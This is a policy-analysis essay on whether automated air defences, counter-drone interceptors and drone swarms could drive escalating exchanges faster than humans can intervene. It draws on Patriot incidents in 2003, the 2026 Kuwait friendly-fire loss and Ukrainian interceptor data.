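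Hawley and the Defense Science Board both wanted operators to have more control, but their arguments also suggest how hard that would be. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Hawley warned that operators who distrust the software and intervene too often could be overwhelmed in such an attack. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to get that permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the campaign. No one was harmed as a result, because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was covering.

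Both shootdowns happened because the defence was too ready to fire, and neither involved a response by Iraq. They are strong evidence that an automatic system can fire at the wrong target, and that a nominal human check may not prevent this. They provide little evidence about whether two opposing systems could escalate.

### The pilot who fired on a Patriot

The case closest to an exchange was between two US forces. On 24 March, the day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 near the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, a fast anti-radar missile, which destroyed the radar's antenna but hurt nobody.

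The Air Force said the pilot had not known the radar was American, and the Defense Science Board reports that the pilot took it for part of an enemy air defence battery. But by then, many pilots feared the Patriots. Trench Art quotes another F-16 pilot as saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

A person decided to launch the HARM, which then homed in on the radar by itself. It is unclear whether an operator or the software had directed the radar at the F-16, but the Patriot battery did not launch a missile. The exchange had two steps, a radar lock and an attack on the radar, and a person chose at least the second.

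The incident could have gone further, because a Patriot battery in automatic mode might have launched an interceptor at the HARM. A HARM is an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that Patriot crews could shoot at in self-defence and that the software had mistaken the Tornado for a day earlier. The two incidents together contain most of a closed loop, since a radar lock prompted the launch of an anti-radiation missile in one and a supposed anti-radiation missile prompted the launch of an interceptor in the other. For the loop to close, both sides would need automatic weapons, and the defence's reaction would have to trigger another attack.

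### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

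Fighters also defend airspace, but readers could easily take "air defenses" to mean only missile batteries on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the jet losses to blind spots in advanced weapons and to a current dispute over fully automated ones. The comparison with 2003 was tempting because a Gulf state was under missile attack and friendly jets were being shot down.

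Within about a day, press reports pointed to a human pilot instead. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with early accounts, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three aircraft. TWZ could not confirm this but thought the damage to one of the jets fitted an air-to-air attack. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace.

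Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited sources who no longer favoured ground fire as the explanation. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. The pilot found the mistake "perplexing" because pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder and, if it doesn't return a friendly reply, check the aircraft visually. But Kuwaiti forces were on edge. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

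The official investigation appears to have published no findings. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still relied on unnamed sources in June 2026. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses only to "friendly fire". The claim that a Kuwaiti pilot shot down the aircraft is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

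If this account is right, a person in a cockpit fired, making much the same mistake as Patriot's software did in 2003. Automation may still have played a part, since a pilot can act on a false label that a computer put on a track. But the speed of an incident and the sophistication of the weapons are poor evidence of whether a person or a machine decided to fire. Classifying such a case as a failure of automation requires knowing which weapon fired, what mode it was in, and what the operator had seen.

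The US Navy had a similar loss in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier for a threat and shot it down. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Hawley had found much the same weaknesses among Patriot crews, so taking a weapon out of automatic mode would not by itself remove them.

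### Hitting a missile while its engines still burn

The strongest pressure to automate comes from boost-phase interception, which means destroying a missile while its engines are still burning. Golden Dome, the national missile shield that the Trump administration began planning in 2025, could include orbital interceptors for this purpose. A missile in this phase gives off a bright flame and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for only about 170 seconds, and defenders cannot fire for about the first 45 seconds because sensors must detect the launch and track the missile for long enough to aim.

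That leaves at most 125 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight. An interceptor averaging 4 km/s, an illustrative speed, could cover 500 km in that time if it launched immediately. Each second spent deciding shortens its reach by 4 km. The area one interceptor can protect is proportional to the square of its reach, so the number needed in orbit rises quickly as the decision takes longer.

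The Earth's surface measures about 510 million km². Dividing this by the area of a circle with the interceptor's reach as its radius gives a rough minimum for having one interceptor within range of any launch site:

| Time for a decision | Reach | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 km | about 650 |
| 30 seconds | 380 km | about 1,120 |
| 60 seconds | 260 km | about 2,400 |

This estimate ignores the interceptor's altitude, its acceleration and the gaps between neighbouring circles, so a real system would probably need more interceptors. The proportions are more reliable than the totals. Allowing half a minute for human judgement requires about 70% more interceptors, and allowing a full minute requires nearly four times as many. These numbers also assume one interceptor against one missile. If an attacker launched ten missiles at once from the same place, the defender would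 need ten interceptors within range.

No head of government could receive a report and consider it in 30 seconds. If Golden Dome is to attack missiles in their boost phase, somebody will have to give permission beforehand, either to officers constantly on watch or to the software.

General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, spoke in 2026 of selectable automation, which would let people choose how much the system does by itself. Commanders could keep a person in the loop when a false alarm seems more likely than an attack, but they would not have more time once a missile had taken off. They would have to choose the setting in advance, and they would be most tempted to choose the fastest one in a crisis, when a mistaken shot would do the most harm. The officer who gave the fatal order in 2003 was also using a system with selectable automation, and lost track of which setting was selected.

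A better safeguard might be the ability to call off an interceptor in flight. If an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach its target, the software could launch it at once, and a person could use part of the flight to judge whether the detected launch was an attack. If called off, an interceptor launched by mistake would be wasted and might cause some alarm abroad, but it would not destroy anything. This works only if the interceptor can receive the order and someone is ready to send it. Patriot crews had that option in 2003 but did not use it.

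This may all remain theoretical, because Guetlein also left open whether the United States would build space-based interceptors at all. The calculation above suggests one reason it might not, since even with an instant decision, the defence would need hundreds of interceptors in orbit for each missile that might be launched from one place.

### Why a fast defence doesn't close the loop

Missile defence resembles the 2010 flash crash in its speed, but an interception doesn't prompt another launch the way one trading program's sale prompted the next. By the time an interceptor destroys a missile, the attacker has usually chosen its targets and launched its missiles, so the next one comes as planned whether or not the last one got through.

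Suppose that a defence fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, which gives it a gain of two. If the interceptors cause no further launches, the attacker's gain is zero, and so is the gain over the full loop:

2 × 0 = 0.

Responding within a millisecond rather than a minute makes no difference to whether a missile defence interacts with the attacker or only reacts. A fast defence can also make a crisis safer, because if it stops an attack, leaders have fewer deaths to avenge and less reason to retaliate immediately.

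An attacker could change this by programming its launchers to react to interceptions. For example, software could count the missiles the defence destroys and automatically launch a replacement for each. If the defence stopped 90% of every salvo, each salvo would be 0.9 times as large as the one before, and an initial ten missiles would lead to about 100 in total before the exchange died out. If the software launched two replacements for each loss, each salvo would be 1.8 times as large as the one before, and the fifth round of replacements would contain about 190 missiles, if the attacker had that many.

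Even this exchange would be slow. A missile flying at 300 m/s needs over five minutes to travel 100 km, so those five rounds would take almost half an hour. Even if the defender fights each missile at machine speed, people would have minutes to think in each round. An officer could stop the launches during any of them, although nothing would require the officer to do so. Ammunition also limits the exchange, since a destroyer or a Patriot battery can't reload its missile launchers during an attack.

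Defences against cheap drones face more targets at closer range, but the question is still whether shooting down one drone causes another to take off.

### Anti-radar weapons, mistakes and other states' territory

Anti-radar weapons come closest to creating a loop in which automated defences and attacking weapons react to each other. A Patriot battery needs its radar to guide interceptors, but anti-radar weapons can home in on the radar's signal. Suppose that several drones like the Harpy are circling near a battery that is in automatic mode. One of them detects the radar and dives. The battery fires at it and keeps its radar on to guide the shot, which can trigger the next drone to dive. Each response helps to cause the next, and neither side's operators have to approve anything.

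This loop would probably run for a few rounds and then stop. Each drone is either shot down or destroys the radar, and without the radar the remaining drones have no signal to attack. The battery could also switch the radar off, but then it could not detect targets. The exchange would grow only if more drones joined in each round, or if neighbouring radars switched on to cover for the one under attack and drew in weapons from a wider area. That is conceivable along a front where both sides have many such systems, but the exchange would still end fairly soon, when the drones or interceptors within reach ran out. Each round would also be slower than in jamming, because a drone takes far longer to dive than a jammer takes to respond to a pulse.

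A defence can also turn into an attack if it fires at whoever launched the weapon. Trophy, for example, works out where an incoming rocket came from and can pass the position to the tank's crew. As long as the crew decides whether to shoot, a person remains in the exchange. If both sides' tanks fired at such positions automatically, a single stray shot could have them shooting at each other within seconds. Each shot could then provoke another, which doesn't happen when a defence only intercepts incoming weapons.

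A mistaken launch can give an opponent its first reason to fight. The aircraft that Patriot hit in 2003 belonged to allies, who responded by tightening the rules. If the F/A-18 had belonged to a hostile state that was still at peace with the United States, its government might have treated the loss as an attack. An opponent could also mistake an interceptor's launch for the start of an attack. In both cases a machine could start the crisis, but the crisis would become a flash war only if machines also retaliated.

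Defences that fire over another state's territory add a further risk, because an interceptor that misses can fall there, and one that hits a missile early may leave the warhead to fall on a country along its path. In November 2022 a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Many people first suspected a Russian attack on a NATO member. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. They had time to find out because no Polish weapon was set to fire back automatically.

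A boost-phase defence has to hit missiles over or near the country that launched them. In its first minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead. Launch announcements and the direction of flight would help to tell them apart, but a launch site under watch in a crisis might also be testing a missile. The software would have seconds to choose. If it chose wrongly, the United States would have destroyed another state's rocket above that state's own territory. The interception would be over in about two minutes, and the other government would then have to decide how to interpret the shot.

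## How automated is the fight between drones and counter-drone defences?

Software now does much of the tracking and steering in drone defence, but a person usually still chooses the target and gives the order to attack it. Attacking drones often need no operator once they are in the air. Most of them don't respond to what the defence does, so destroying one has little effect on the others.

The best recent evidence comes from Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran. The main threat in both is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates its operators chose before launch and explodes there. Russia builds its own versions, called Geran. The standard model has a propeller and flies at about 185 km/h, while newer jet-powered ones fly up to about three times as fast.

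### From detection to the shot

In Ukraine, an interception usually starts with radar or microphones that pick up a drone's engine. A battle management system combines these feeds and helps put a pilot in the right place, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

The crew then has to work out what the object is. About a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam and plywood decoys, meant to use up interceptors and overload sensors. A decoy can look much like a Shahed on radar, so the crew may not be sure until a camera gets close.

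The defenders then choose a weapon. Besides aircraft and jammers, Ukraine relies on short-range missiles, interceptor drones and mobile fire groups, which are gun crews in vehicles (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026)). The choice depends heavily on cost, because a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000, while an interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and a missile for the NASAMS air defence system over $1 million. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes software that ranks the incoming drones for human operators, who approve or change the list. There seems to be no public evidence that Ukraine lets software choose the weapon on its own.

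Gun crews have the least time to aim and fire. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Tripling a drone's speed would only cut a minute to 20 seconds, so the six-second cases probably also involve late detection. In those cases, gunners have as little time to identify a target as the crew of USS Gravely did.

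Ukraine's private air defence units, which protect companies' sites, have destroyed more than 60 targets with automated turrets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). One Ukrainian brigade also claims that its ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November 2026 (Katola, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, 2026). But a turret or robot can aim by itself while a remote operator decides when to fire, so we can't tell from these labels who authorised the shots.

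A jammer can cut drones off from satellite navigation or from their operators without hitting them, and one transmitter can affect many drones at once. It can also disrupt the defenders' own equipment, which gives commanders a reason to control when it is on.

Energy from a laser or microwave weapon crosses a kilometre in about three microseconds, but a laser typically has to hold its beam on one spot for several seconds to burn through, so it deals with drones one at a time. Fog or rain also weakens it. A microwave weapon can disrupt the electronics of several drones in its beam. Reliable response times from combat are hard to find for either weapon. Neither is among the forces and weapons that Ukraine's General Staff credited for its interceptions in October 2026.

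### What terminal guidance does

With terminal guidance, software steers the last part of a weapon's flight towards a target that a person has chosen. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026) describes how this works on the LITAVR, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company F-Drones:

1. The pilot flies the interceptor towards the incoming drone.
2. The system highlights the target, usually from up to 2 km away, depending on the weather.
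3. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses an "Intercept" button.
4. The interceptor flies to the target by itself. The pilot can still change its thrust or detonate it.

The LITAVR reaches 300 km/h. It needs about a minute to close a 2 km gap when chasing a propeller-driven Shahed from behind, and about 15 seconds when the two meet head-on. Even 15 seconds leaves an alert operator time to call off the attack.

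Terminal guidance helps because a jammer can no longer spoil an attack by cutting the pilot's link in the last few seconds. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. That estimate is for drone strikes in general, so it may not apply to hitting a Shahed in flight.

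A defence that has only terminal guidance needs a person to pick another target after each hit or miss. A defence that chooses its own targets can attack the next one immediately, so it could keep a runaway exchange going.

Some systems suggest targets but leave the choice to a person. DroneXL (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes a demonstration of the P1-SUN interceptor by its Ukrainian maker, SkyFall. The software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the system to follow the target and let go of the controls. The pilot then pressed a button to strike.

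The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* makes the most ambitious official claim, announcing a system that automates 95% of an interception, from launching the interceptor to destroying the Shahed. An operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, and the software does the rest. DroneXL identifies the maker as MaXon and reports that Ukrainian forces made their first confirmed combat interceptions with it on 8 June 2026.

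The ministry did not explain how it calculated the 95%, and the figure is a poor guide to who is in control. If an interception takes five minutes and the operator's part takes 15 seconds, the process is 95% automated by time, even though nothing happens without the operator's order. Libertad Digital's *La revolución silenciosa de Ucrania* (2026) also points out that no independent figures exist on how often the system hits its targets or how well it copes with Russian jamming.

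### Who flies the interceptors and who gives the order

In early 2026, people still flew most interceptor drones by hand. "Our pilots mostly operate manually," a commander in Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told Air Force Times, and said of AI features that "sometimes they just aren't working". In February, interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, a success rate of about 24%. President Zelensky had earlier given an average success rate of over 60%, but he may have left out flights that never found a target.

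No official figure exists for the share of interceptions that use terminal guidance. The closest available evidence is a claim by the manufacturer SkyFall, which said in June that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions. If "dozens" means fewer than 100 and "thousands" means at least 2,000, the share was below 5%. It has probably risen since, because F-Drones, for one, has fitted terminal guidance to every new LITAVR since March 2026.

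Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster Brave1, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* that Ukraine sometimes kept a human in the loop but "mostly" used a looser form of control, a human on the loop, because decisions have to be fast. He said this was much more effective against Shaheds.

This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. An operator who has to select each target and order each attack is in the loop, even if software does all the flying. Hrytseniuk may have meant only the final approach, when the operator can call off the interceptor but no longer has to approve anything. If he meant that software was already starting most attacks by itself in May, Ukraine would have been using technology well ahead of the system its defence ministry presented as new in June.

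### The size of the attacks

Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds at Ukraine in October 2026, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, or 75% (Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026)). It destroyed 89% of the conventional Shaheds and 66% of the jet-powered ones, which implies that about 60% of the drones had jet engines.

Ukraine is getting better at stopping the faster, jet-powered Shaheds. It stopped about 55% of them in September, according to UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026), and 77% in the last full week of November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. All these rates come from Ukraine's government or armed forces, which have an interest in reassuring the public.

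The number of drones varies greatly from night to night. In a private tally in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, Owl Insight (2026) counted 6,421 Russian drones over the nights of November, with a low of 96 and a high of 707. Hrytseniuk put a larger barrage in May at more than 1,300 Shaheds in 24 hours.

Ukraine attacks on a similar or larger scale. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,441 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16–17 November and about 15,800 over the whole month (Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026)). The ministry does not publish how many got through, so Russia's interception rate cannot be calculated from these claims.

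The United States and Israel started a war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and US allies in the Gulf. By 3 March, it had sent more than 1,000 drones at the Gulf states, over 800 of them at the United Arab Emirates. The Gulf states were poorly prepared. *Gulf defences unprepared for Iranian drones, analysts say* (Rabechault, 2026) quotes a European industry source who said that the region had nothing like Ukraine's acoustic sensors and interceptor drones. The Gulf states used missile systems such as NASAMS, whose missiles cost far more than a Shahed drone. The United States later sent Merops, an American interceptor drone proven in Ukraine, to protect its own forces there.

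By 10 May, a month after a ceasefire, the Emirates had counted 2,265 intercepted drones (Dincel, 2026, *UAE says it 'successfully engaged' 2 drones from Iran amid regional escalation*). The Gulf states' combined total passed 7,000 missiles and drones in June (Gulf Times, 2026, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*). These totals do not show who authorised the shots or how much of the work was automated. A Kuwaiti pilot probably had a role in the loss of three American jets, which suggests that pilots made at least some of the decisions.

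### When approval becomes the bottleneck

Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* makes the usual argument for more automation, that an operator can handle only so many targets a minute while an attacker can always send more. How soon this becomes a problem depends on how long each decision takes and how long the defence can safely wait.

Suppose ten operators each need 20 seconds to check a target and approve an attack, and software then flies the interceptor. Together they can approve 30 attacks a minute. If more than 30 drones arrive within a minute, a queue forms.

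The time available to decide on an interception depends on the drone's speed. Assume radar detects a drone 25 km from the interceptor's launch site and the defence wants to hit it at least 5 km away. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h needs one minute to cover those 5 km. A propeller-driven Shahed takes about six and a half minutes to reach the meeting point, which leaves about five and a half minutes to decide. A jet-powered one flying at 500 km/h leaves 84 seconds.

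| Drones arriving evenly over one minute | Time until the last one is approved | Propeller-driven | Jet-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 seconds | In time | In time |
| 60 | 70 seconds | In time | In time |
| 120 | About 3 minutes | In time | Too late |
| 200 | Nearly 6 minutes | Too late | Too late |

Under these assumptions, approval becomes the bottleneck at just under 70 jet-powered drones a minute, or about 190 propeller-driven ones. The defence would also need an interceptor ready for each drone, and an interceptor slower than its target gets only one chance to hit it.

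Flying interceptors by hand limits a defence much more than having people approve each attack. If each interception occupies a pilot for five minutes, ten pilots can engage only ten of the jet-powered drones in time, even if they decide instantly. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from automating the flight, and people can still approve each attack.

A gun crew with six seconds can't spend 20 seconds on even the first drone, so, as with Phalanx, somebody has to decide beforehand what the crew or turret may fire at.

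Real attacks are usually far less dense than those in the table. Even 1,441 drones in a twelve-hour night average only two a minute across all of Russia's defended territory. But attackers try to make many drones reach the same city together, and the local crews then face most of them at once.

### Whether the loop closes

The loop could close only if attacking drones responded automatically to the defence, for example by evading an interceptor or striking its launch site, but most Shaheds just continue along their route. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) likewise models attackers that follow a fixed plan, because they lack information about the defending drones' positions, while the defenders track them and adjust.

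Russia appears to launch about as many Shahed drones as it can build, however many Ukraine shoots down. According to figures in Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026), it launched more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, or about 5,900 a month, while its factories made about 5,800 a month. In the terms used for missile defence, the attacker's gain, meaning how much it increases launches in response to losses, is close to zero.

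Both sides have automated defences. Russia's Boomerang interceptor drones can hold a target automatically, according to The Insider. But each side's interceptors respond to the other's attack drones, not to its interceptors, so the two defences don't trigger each other.

People respond to the other side's defences over days or months. Russia has fitted some drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights that dazzle the cameras of pursuing interceptors. It also changes the drones' routes and altitudes, and Ukraine moves its radars after studying earlier strikes. Militaries sometimes attack the defences themselves. Iran claimed to have destroyed an American drone defence system in Bahrain and to have hit early-warning radars at another base (Shafaq News' *Iran intercepts drone as IRGC strikes US, Israeli targets in Gulf*). These exchanges can escalate a war, but they don't require a response within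 seconds.

### Pressure to remove the operator

Several developments could lead the two sides' automated systems to react directly to each other. Russia has armed some of its drones with air-to-air missiles to shoot back at whatever is hunting them. If software fired such a missile as soon as it detected an interceptor, and the defence automatically sent two more interceptors in reply, each side's action would trigger the other's. The exchange would probably end after a round or two, because these drones can carry very few missiles. It could last longer if the drones shared warnings and nearby ones turned to attack the interceptors' launch site.

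On the defending side, SkyFall says it is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, wants a new jet-powered interceptor to find and destroy drones without an operator (LB.ua's *Федоров заявив що новий український перехоплювач уже збиває реактивні шахеди* (2026)). Fedorov has since founded a defence company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

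A shortage of people adds to the pressure. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that the country's capacity to build interceptor drones has grown eightfold (*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). But a senior air force officer called staffing the biggest challenge and invited gamers to join the crews (Romanenko, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, 2026). In June, each pilot could still handle only one interception at a time. A person supervising several at once would have less attention for each and might end up approving whatever the software suggested.

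Cost discourages a closed loop, mainly for the attacker. A Shahed is useful because it is cheap enough to lose. Sensors that detect an interceptor, software that evades it and missiles to shoot it down would raise the price, and Russia might do better to spend the money on more drones. The calculation is less clear for the defender, because wasting an interceptor costs little, while saving an operator's salary or a power station is worth a lot.

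Weather and range also keep people involved. Cloud and fog shorten the distance at which a camera can recognise a target, and cold drains batteries, so an automatic system that works on a clear day may need human help on a winter night. When an interceptor flies for several minutes, the operator has time to check the target and loses little by doing so.

The risk to civilians is probably the best reason to keep a person in charge of firing. Stray bullets and drone wreckage fall to the ground, so over a city it may be safer to wait a few seconds or let a decoy pass. Software also has to distinguish drones from aircraft carrying people. This is easier in Ukraine, which closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. The Gulf states have some of the world's busiest airports, so launching an interceptor at every unidentified radar track would be much more dangerous near Dubai than near Kharkiv.

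## Can swarms and autonomous aircraft get into exchanges that no one can stop in time?

Two swarms that met at close range could probably destroy each other before anyone stopped them, if both sides had let them fire without approval. The drones in a swarm constantly adjust to each other and could adjust to an opponent in the same way, whereas a Shahed drone keeps to its route whatever the interceptors do. The fight would be short because small drones soon run out of ammunition and battery power. In the best-documented combat use so far, however, swarms have been small and people have chosen the targets.

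### Swarms and salvos

*Drone Swarms* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, reserves the word "swarm" for drones that coordinate, though reporters often use it for any large drone attack. A hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a salvo, even if they all take off at once. They come much closer to a swarm if they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group.

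By this test, Russia's mass Shahed attacks are salvos. So was Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones on 1 June 2025. Spiderweb's coordination came from eighteen months of human planning. The difference matters because a drone that doesn't react to what happens around it can't take part in a closed loop.

### How the drones coordinate

A flock of starlings has no leader. Each bird reacts to its neighbours, and thousands of these reactions produce the flock's movement. Drones can follow similar local rules. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version in its simulations. Each drone moves away from neighbours less than 2 units away, moves towards those between 2 and 3 units away, and ignores the rest. A pull towards a shared destination makes the whole group travel.

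Drones can also send each other messages. In another simulation by the same researchers, underwater vehicles each searched one part of an area. In one example where some vehicles were lost, the group covered only 66% of the area without communication, but with it, the survivors rearranged their search to fill the gaps.

Messages soon become a burden as a swarm grows, because the number of pairs of drones that may need to communicate rises much faster than the number of drones. Three drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300 and 100 form 4,950. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that drones running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Messages can also spread mistakes. If one drone mistook a glint of sunlight for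 a rocket flame, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, its message could alarm the whole swarm.

The software also has to divide tasks among the drones. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that the Russian V2U attack drone does this with coloured wings. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next, but if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. More flexible swarms hold a kind of auction, in which each task goes to the drone that can do it using the least time or battery power. When Clark and colleagues simulated drones chasing scattered targets, the target that had got furthest away was assigned first, to the nearest drone. A computer can make such assignments in milliseconds.

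### Simple rules with surprising results

Even the V2U's simple rule can fail, because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

Larger groups are harder to predict. Clark and colleagues simulated 40 attackers against 40 defenders with identical weapons and flight performance. The defenders flew straight at the centre of the attacking group, while the attackers had an extra rule to steer around any defender that came close. The attackers spread out and slipped past, the defenders turned to chase them, and the attackers destroyed every defender and the target. The researchers found this advantage hard to foresee without running the simulation.

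Unarmed swarms can also behave unpredictably when they meet. In *The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms* (2018), two simulated flocks of 25 merged, circled together or scattered, depending on the angle at which they met and how strongly they reacted to each other. A small delay in communication almost eliminated the merging.

*The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision* (Kamimoto, Hindes and Schwartz, 2023) studied two swarms of 50 drones that had locked together and were circling a fixed point. Both swarms followed the same rules, and the researchers varied only how strongly the drones repelled each other at close range. At a strength of 0.51, the motion repeated regularly. At 0.89 it was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon led to completely different paths. Describing 95% of the motion took 4 basic patterns in the regular case and about 140 in the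 chaotic case.

Chaos is different from escalation, and these swarms had no means of escalating. But chaos would make an operator's job harder, because someone watching a hundred tangled drones on a screen may be unable to tell whether they are about to attack, which lengthens the intervention time. Testing in advance would be of limited help because, as Altmann and Sauer pointed out, neither side has the other's software.

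### Simulated battles

In the simulations by Clark and colleagues, the result of a battle flips once the defenders pass a critical number. With *N* attackers, that number is about

N_eff ≈ A × N × (λ_a / λ_d)^0.6.

Here λ_a and λ_d are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire, and *A* depends on the range of their weapons. Nearly all the attackers survive if there are far fewer than N_eff defenders, and nearly none survive if there are far more. Doubling the number of attackers doubles N_eff, but doubling their rate of fire raises it only by about half. Range can matter far more, because the attacking swarm in effect becomes 10 to 100 times larger if the defenders' weapons fall short of a certain range.

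*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulated battles of up to 2,066 attackers against 200 defenders and found that a common modeling shortcut gives badly wrong forecasts. Some models calculate each drone's chance of survival but let drones that have almost certainly been destroyed keep driving attackers away, which the paper calls "ghost herding". With this shortcut, 21 defenders seemed enough to stop 50 attackers whose weapons had a 10% longer range. Two models without it put the number at 52 and 65, so a commander who relied on the shortcut would send less than half the drones needed.

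These battles show little about how a fight would start, since both swarms attack from the outset. They suggest that a fight would end through losses, because destroyed drones never return and each swarm can only shrink. The opponent also may not react to the other side's moves. In one run from *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), automatically assigned defenders stopped all ten attackers, but the attackers followed fixed patterns of movement.

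### Field trials

DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested large swarms with real vehicles. It began in 2017 and held six field experiments (DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). In the last one, at a mock town in Fort Campbell, a single user controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system, and Northrop Grumman demonstrated one user controlling 174 vehicles (C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*). A user could tell Raytheon's swarm to map a building, and the software would choose which vehicles to send. The tasks included reconnaissance and patrol.

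Other people supported the single user. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by one of the OFFSET teams, describes a commander who planned the mission, an operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, and a field officer with a support crew. The team needed field staff partly because the batteries ran down quickly.

More recent trials have been smaller but closer to combat. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that the British Army tested eight drones that an operator commands as a group by setting an overall objective. It also describes a September test by Lockheed Martin in which defensive drones formed a three-dimensional barrier against an opposing swarm and shifted as that swarm changed course. The company said the barrier held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection. The report doesn't say whether the opposing swarm was also adjusting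 to the barrier, which would have created a closed loop in which each side moved in response to the other.

### Swarms in combat

Ukraine has the best-documented combat swarms. The company Swarmer says its software has been in combat since April 2024. An officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown up to eight. Swarmer had tested the software with 25 drones and was preparing to test it with 100. In a typical attack, one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The operator sets the search area and orders the attack once the scout has found a target. The software then determines which drone attacks first and when to drop the bombs.

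Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the technology could not yet be trusted to decide "what's a valid target" (Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026)). In the same report, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre said swarms were still "in the testing phase", and Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a rival drone company, called them "totally overhyped". These statements can all be true if Swarmer uses "swarm" to mean groups of three and the others use it to mean groups of hundreds. RUSI, a London defence think tank, likewise finds no swarming on a meaningful scale in Ukraine (*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*).

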